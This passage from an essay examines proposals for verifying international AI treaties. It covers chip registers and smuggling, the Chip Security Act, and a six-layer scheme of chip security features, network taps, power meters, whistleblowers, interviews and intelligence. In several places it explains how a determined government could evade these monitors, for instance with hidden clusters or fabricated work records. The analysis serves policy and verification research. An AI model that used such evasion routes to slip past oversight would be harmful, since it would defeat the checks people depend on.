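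This objection is stronger against export controls than against Baker's treaty. Export controls must keep chips from a country that wants them, whereas under the treaty that country would have agreed to inspections, including of its own chip factories. Better algorithms are a harder problem for the treaty, because they make smaller hidden stocks of chips dangerous. Another point in the commentary is that even one crude nuclear weapon transforms a state's position, while AI's value rises gradually. This difference may help Baker's case, because a Verifier that overlooks a few hundred chips has missed far less than one that overlooks enough plutonium for a bomb.

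Other critics focus on AI's uses. A 2024 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists accepts that AI chips, like enriched uranium, are a scarce input, but says AI has no counterpart to the sharp distinction between civil and military nuclear programmes. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, go further and call meaningful verification "almost impossible" against an adversary. They argue that the same model can write a legal brief and a phishing campaign, leaving inspectors nothing to count. They also expect China to sign an agreement and cheat while the United States complies.

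Baker's scheme avoids part of this problem because it checks chips and training runs, not each later use of a model. It would therefore miss the harmful use of a permitted model. The prediction that China would cheat is a reason to demand inspections, but it does not settle whether they would be good enough. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to inspections while deeply distrusting each other.

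Daley (2026) thinks limited monitoring is possible but makes the most searching criticism. *Proving the Negative* argues that the obstacles reinforce one another. A state that fears spying restricts what inspectors can see. That leaves doubt about compliance, which domestic opponents use to demand stricter checks, and stricter checks increase the fear of spying. Better AI makes this worse, because a rival can combine inspection data with satellite images and hiring records, or store the data and analyse it years later with stronger tools. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a full test ban and the United States wanted seven. Daley treats both numbers as political judgements about how much doubt to accept.

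Baker discusses secrecy, cost and legal barriers separately, so the paper does not address this directly. The best reply in it is that chip accounting exposes fairly little. An inspector who matches serial numbers learns how many chips a rival has and where they are, but not what it trains on them. Daley proposes testing how much a monitoring method leaks before governments rely on it, which is close to the research Baker recommends. Scientists spent two decades on such joint work for the test ban, and Daley thinks that would be too long for AI.

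### Arms control outside the nuclear field

Baker chose nuclear arms control because states have by far the most experience with verification there. In other fields, Baker counts only two major arms control agreements with verification requirements since the Second World War. But this choice also means studying the field in which governments most often overcame their objections. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) includes failures in its case studies, such as the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal inspections. The United States rejected one proposal for verifying compliance with the convention, partly to protect companies' secrets. The Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme in violation of the convention until defectors exposed it.

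Biotechnology may be the closer parallel in one respect, because the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or weapons, much as a data centre can serve hospitals or armies. Daley places AI between biotechnology and missiles, because a large cluster of chips is at least big, hard to move and in need of a lot of power. The biological case matters to Baker's argument because it shows that the need for secrecy can prevent verification when nobody has a way to protect the secrets.

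Two analyses from a project at Uppsala University compare many treaties at once. In one of them, *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues score 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on the strength of their verification. START I gets 59, New START 57 and the INF Treaty 54, while the Biological Weapons Convention gets 19. They find that political symmetry explains the top scores better than the danger of the weapons does. Washington and Moscow had equal reason and ability to demand strict checks. A treaty between the United States and China could have that symmetry too, unless one side believes it is winning.

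Andersson Sundén and colleagues looked at 33 treaties and found that international inspectorates use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other. For AI, they propose continuous monitoring of power grids, chip exports and cloud services, with site visits when something looks wrong. Baker's chip accounting relies much more on routine visits. Remote monitoring would be less intrusive, though Kimpson, Baker and Graham later found that power readings alone do little to limit hidden computing.

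Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* argues instead that only nine states have nuclear weapons mainly because most others weighed the benefits and drawbacks and decided against them. If so, inspectors rarely faced a determined cheat, and their success is weaker evidence of how they would cope with a technology that many governments want.

### Chip tracking and smuggling in 2026

The United States is now considering a limited form of chip accounting, mainly to enforce its controls on exports to China. IAPS, a US think tank, summarises a report with evidence that smugglers are moving substantial quantities of advanced AI chips into China (*Compute Policy*). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged this for the first time on 3 December 2026, according to NPR (*What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026). He told senators that Nvidia had complied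 with export controls (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026).

The number of smuggled chips may be large. In March the Justice Department charged three people with illegally sending China $2.5 billion worth of servers and other AI technology, according to Sputnik (2026), a Russian state outlet. If all $2.5 billion was for servers, at an assumed $50,000 per chip, the shipments would have contained 50,000 chips, five times the low end of Baker's estimate for a serious violation. A future treaty would start with an unknown number of chips that inspectors could not trace through sellers' records. China could declare them, but inspectors would struggle to prove that the declaration was complete.

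The main proposal in Congress is the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025. It would require exporters to have a way to detect diverted chips, such as inspections, company statements or a "ping" that makes the chip report its location. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers a ping within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 km of the server that sent the ping. IAPS has published a design that works on existing chips.

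The chip industry's trade association calls the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Nvidia is a member, but its representatives privately told one of the bill's sponsors that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia also plans to make tracking mandatory for certain foreign customers, according to Radar Digital's *Jensen Huang testifies in Congress and Nvidia strengthens chip controls* (2026).

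In mid-November, Congress was still considering whether to add the bill to the annual defence act, with a final text due in December. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a writer without legal experience, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March. That version gives the government up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. "Periodic" inspections are only one of the options, and that wording does not guarantee the random or short-notice visits in Baker's design, which matter because an owner who knows the date of a visit has time to move chips.

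Such a law could still provide part of the early, incomplete system that Baker recommends, because companies and officials would gain experience in tracking chips abroad. But it would be one-sided, because the United States would track the chips it exports while China would gain no right to check American data centres. The scheme would also not cover chips that China makes for itself. Location checks would miss Chinese companies that rent computing power remotely from a data centre in another country, since the chips would be where the records say they are.

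## The 2025 proposal: six layers for checking how AI chips are used

A complete register of AI chips would show where the chips are, but not what they compute. Baker addresses that problem in a 2025 working paper, most of which he wrote, with Gabriel Kulp and Lennart Heim of RAND, Oliver Marks of the University of Bristol and Miles Brundage of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute. They reviewed the literature, interviewed 18 experts in fields from hardware security to international relations, and looked for ways a determined government could get around each verification method. Their main scheme uses only methods for which they could outline a plausible defence against every evasion they had thought of. They left building and testing the scheme to others.

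### Four things to establish

The scheme starts from the IAEA's distinction between a correct declaration and a complete one. Take a rule that every large model must pass a safety test before its developer deploys it to the mass market. The Verifier has to establish four things:

1. The developer did the declared work as stated. Otherwise it could submit a mild model for the test and serve customers a more dangerous one.
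2. The declared work meets the rules. A developer might honestly declare a model that failed the test, or never took it, and hope that nobody notices.
3. Declared data centres do no undeclared work. The developer could run an untested model on the same chips as the approved one.
4. Nobody has a large hidden cluster of chips, where an untested model could run out of sight.

If all four hold, no large-scale use of AI chips can break the rule. Small violations of several kinds could still add up to a large one, so Baker and colleagues suggest setting the threshold for each check below the overall threshold, for example at half of it. Some rules need fewer checks. For example, to enforce a cap on how many chips a state owns, a Verifier only has to look for hidden clusters.

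A "layer" is a set of similar methods that covers all four points. Three of the six layers rely on technology and the other three on people.

### Security features in the chips

In the most direct layer, AI chips record their own work. A feature called secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software. That software could record which code, data and model the chip processes, and sign the record with a secret key. The Verifier compares the signed records with the declaration. Under the safety-test rule, a record could show that a service's answers came from the model that passed. Chips could also count their records, which would expose any that the developer deleted. Chips could be built to run only with regularly renewed permission, which would make hidden clusters useless.

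The main weakness is that the Verifier has to trust the chips. Researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop defeated an Intel security module that had a high official certification. A rival state may also distrust the company that designed a chip or the factory that made it. Manufacturers usually can't fix a flaw in finished hardware, and replacing 4 million of Nvidia's H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

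### Network taps and power meters

Separate devices avoid some of these problems, because both sides can agree on a simple design and add the devices to existing data centres. Network taps sit on the connections between chips, servers or racks and copy a random sample of the passing data. The Verifier then checks whether the declared work would have produced that traffic.

In 2025 nobody had a complete method for this analysis. Tapping the links between individual chips would also require new hardware designs, because those links are often proprietary and carry around a terabyte a second. Taps between servers are easier to install but show less of the work. At 100 gigabytes a second, a server tap would fill a one-terabyte disk in ten seconds, so it could keep only samples.

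The other external layer uses analog sensors to measure physical quantities such as power draw and temperature. The Verifier uses the readings to estimate how much computing a cluster did, and compares this with what the declared work needed. To confirm the declared work itself, the Verifier re-runs random parts of it on trusted chips, as in Shavit's scheme. Sampling works here as it does for counting chips, provided that false work would fail the test. It might not, because a developer might be able to fabricate records that pass. Researchers have devised further tests to detect fabrication, but have tried them only in limited experiments.

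Comparing the totals is also hard, as an invented example shows. A cluster of 10,000 chips runs for 30 days, which makes 7.2 million chip-hours. Each chip can do at most 10^15 operations a second, and the developer declares work that took 10^25 operations. The chip-hours that this work explains are

10^25 ÷ (10^15 × 3,600 × *u*),

where *u* is the share of its top speed that a chip achieves in practice. At 50%, the declared work explains about 5.6 million chip-hours, so nearly a quarter of the cluster's time is unexplained. At 39%, it explains almost everything. A wasteful but honest developer therefore looks much like an efficient cheat unless the Verifier knows how fast the work could have run. Real values range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work and the hardware. Sensors can narrow the range, but Kimpson, Baker and Graham's later finding about power readings suggests that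 meters alone won't settle the matter.

### Staff and spies

The remaining three layers depend on how hard it is for many people to keep a secret. Large models have taken hundreds of people to build. Published credits list 287 contributors to GPT-4 (not counting Microsoft's staff), 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini.

In the proposed whistleblower programmes, relevant employees would regularly visit an office that the Verifier controls. All visits would be the same length, so that nobody who reports a violation stands out. Employees could privately read the parts of the declaration that concern their own work and say whether those parts are true. Rewards, anonymity and offers of asylum could encourage them to report violations. A government could undermine the programmes by giving the secret work to a small group of loyal, closely watched people.

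Interviews could catch people even if they don't intend to reveal anything. The Verifier asks staff agreed questions and compares their answers with each other and with the declaration. This fails if complicit staff lie well.

National intelligence agencies compare the declaration with what they learn from informants, intercepted messages and computer intrusions. They don't need the other state's cooperation, and IAEA inspectors have long depended on their tips. But espionage is a more hostile way to check, its evidence is hard for other countries to confirm, and its success is hard to predict.

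These layers also protect the technical ones. For instance, someone trying to sabotage a chip design normally has to get past several rounds of approval at the manufacturer, and each person involved could become a witness.

### Testing a model without seeing it

Baker and colleagues describe two ways to run tests without showing the model weights to a rival's inspectors. One is confidential computing, which some AI chips already offer. Both sides first inspect the test program. The developer then supplies the encrypted model, and the Verifier the encrypted test questions. The chip runs the program and releases only a signed result.

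The other way is a "trusted cluster", a small set of computers that both sides guard. The Verifier supplies and runs the machines, so it can trust the result. The developer controls the surrounding room and limits what information leaves it. A pass or fail result is a single bit, while the weights of a large model can fill terabytes, so the result is too small to leak the model. If a result is unclear, the two sides could agree to release more information, but even a few kilobytes might reveal a valuable algorithm.

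The UK AI Security Institute has tried confidential computing in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, which works on private audits of AI. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a May 2026 meeting, describes current versions of the technology as typically impractical for large-scale training or for running the largest models, with little protection against sophisticated physical attacks.

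### The weakest link

Because a violator needs only one way to evade the scheme, the chance of catching a careful one is roughly the chance of detection at whichever of the four points it covers worst.

Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that a scheme would catch false declarations 90% of the time, declared work that breaks the rules 90%, undeclared work in known data centres 80%, and hidden clusters 50%. A careful violator builds a hidden cluster and faces a 50% chance of detection. Better checks on declarations don't change that. A second, independent 50% check on hidden clusters raises the chance to

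1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%.

A third would raise it to 87.5%, but the violator would then switch to undeclared work in a known data centre and face 80%.

The gain from a second check disappears if both checks fail together, as they may if they rely on the same incomplete list of chips. The six layers may provide fewer than six independent checks against hidden clusters, because taps and meters only monitor chips that the Verifier already knows about. Chips that cannot run without permission would help, but Baker and colleagues concede that the Verifier must first find chip factories, and perhaps older clusters, by other means.

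They think states could start the staff-based layers with little preparation, but it is unclear how reliable these would be. In their view, states could probably circumvent the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on problems such as interpreting network traffic, detecting fabricated records, predicting how efficiently a job should run, and designing secure chips and tamper-proof enclosures. They recommend prototypes and pilot projects first, then test attacks by world-class security teams, and only then mass production.

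### Prototypes and funding since 2025

Most of these problems were receiving little or no work in early 2025. Funders had granted $4.1 million the year before for "FlexHEGs", secure processors that would sit beside AI chips and monitor them. The funders expected to spend another $2–10 million on related hardware.

In August 2026 Tom Milton estimated in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* that the world had spent less than £15 million on technical research into verifying international AI agreements, and that only about 15 engineers worked on it full time. Milton runs Amodo and wants the British government to invest in this research.

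Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with re-running on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The startup Lucid Computing operates a test site with racks of H100 servers. A government-funded team tries to defeat the verification methods there and publishes the results, including failures. This is close to the testing that Baker's paper recommends, but a few racks are much smaller than clusters of thousands of chips.

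In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose instead tapping every data cable between a data centre and the outside world, which avoids the links between chips that are harder to tap. The taps would compute short digital fingerprints of the traffic, and an auditor could later demand the original data and check it against them. The taps would not directly record work that stays inside the building. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya sketches a complete system that operators could add to existing data centres, and invites specialists to find its mistakes.

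More than 100 researchers and engineers attended the *AViD Workshop 2026*. Roy Rinberg of Harvard presented a prototype that addresses an obstacle to re-running: the same model can give different answers to the same input, partly because chips may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. Kulp and Amir Nuriyev discussed early measurements of chips' power use, which might reveal the general type of work the chips are doing without exposing secrets.

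Baker presented a newer idea that uses the chips' memory and might not require new hardware in data centres. In a simple version from the 2025 paper, the Verifier sends a cluster enough data to nearly fill its memory, then asks for it back. If the cluster can return the data, it had little room for a hidden model at that moment.

Methods for proving which model is running may mature first because they have commercial uses. Anthropic has committed to building a prototype that links a model's answers to specific weights. This would help check compliance with the safety-test rule by showing that customers get the model that passed. But by the weakest-link rule, it would do nothing to catch a developer with a hidden cluster.

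### Fewer human witnesses

Baker and colleagues warned that automation could reduce the number of people who would know about a violation. This concern is more pressing now because, according to Milton, Anthropic and OpenAI both think they are close to developing AI systems that build themselves.

A rough calculation shows that the chance of someone reporting a violation depends heavily on how many people know about it. Suppose each of them has an independent 1% chance of reporting it. These figures are also invented. The chance of at least one report is then about 94% with 287 people and 26% with 30. Colleagues influence one another, and a government would choose the 30 for their loyalty, so the chance with 30 people could be even lower.

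Automation would probably weaken staff-based checks unevenly. Researchers and engineers are the people most likely to notice a switched model or a false training record, and AI is taking over their kind of work. Hidden data centres would still need builders, maintenance staff, security guards and suppliers, so the checks may hold up better against them than against false declarations. This would be useful because taps and meters can't monitor unknown chips.

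In a footnote, Baker and colleagues suggest that rules could require AI systems working as engineers to refuse to help with violations and to report them. People could remove that behaviour, but they would then be potential witnesses themselves. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think that with a few years of research, developers could probably make current systems refuse to violate international agreements, but that this may be extremely difficult with future systems. Automation could also help the technical layers, because AI auditors could investigate a model in depth and then have their memories wiped.

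### Safeguards against abuse

Inspection technology could also help a state steal secrets, hold back innovation or concentrate power. Baker and colleagues propose several limits:

- The scheme covers only large-scale computing, which leaves small companies and consumers alone.
- Both sides inspect the taps and sensors, ideally use the same open designs, and restrict what the devices can transmit.
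- Mechanisms that can shut down chips need approval from several parties.
- Staff and Verifiers discuss only agreed subjects.
- They advise against developing better lie detectors for interviews, because governments could easily abuse them.

The limit on scale may be the hardest to keep, because governments will want to lower the threshold as algorithms improve. By the paper's figures, 100 high-end gaming processors match about 33 H100s, so a threshold in the tens of chips would already cover consumer hardware.

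### Reception and two parallel reports

Scher and Thiergart, of MIRI, cited the paper before it was published and credited it with progress on showing that a data centre has too few unexplained chip-hours for a violation. Later interest has come largely from people who work on the same technology. According to *all hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Kulp joined about 40 of them at a workshop, initiated by the Future of Life Institute, on preparing verification for AI treaties.

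The two closest counterparts are the MIRI report and the Oxford report by Harack and colleagues. Both agree that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale computing, but this is not independent confirmation. Brundage co-wrote the Oxford report as well as Baker's, Scher worked on both the MIRI and Oxford reports, and Baker's paper thanks Harack, Scher and Thiergart for comments. The reports differ more on what is ready:

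| | Baker and colleagues | Harack and colleagues (Oxford) | Scher and Thiergart (MIRI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical checks | Probably possible to circumvent until research advances; no date given | Workable within a few years of serious effort; external devices perhaps within months | Mostly years of research away; one FlexHEG design perhaps under two years |
| Staff-based checks | Could start soon; reliability unclear | Quick to set up, but too unreliable to carry an agreement | Whistleblowers and interviews "likely to be effective" |
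| If states needed a deal now | Begin with staff | Rules on data-centre computing not yet verifiable | Physical inspections could often replace missing technology |

Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about politics. MIRI assumes that governments are committed enough to let inspectors into data centres to count chips and install cameras. The Oxford report allows for agreements that cover even secret military and intelligence work, and for violators who spread training across many small data centres. It therefore requires better technology before it calls a rule verifiable.

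The Oxford estimate that external devices would take months also assumes a concentrated effort. Amodo's one-rack pilot was still under way in mid-2026, but with about 15 engineers in the field, nobody has yet made an effort concentrated enough to test the estimate.
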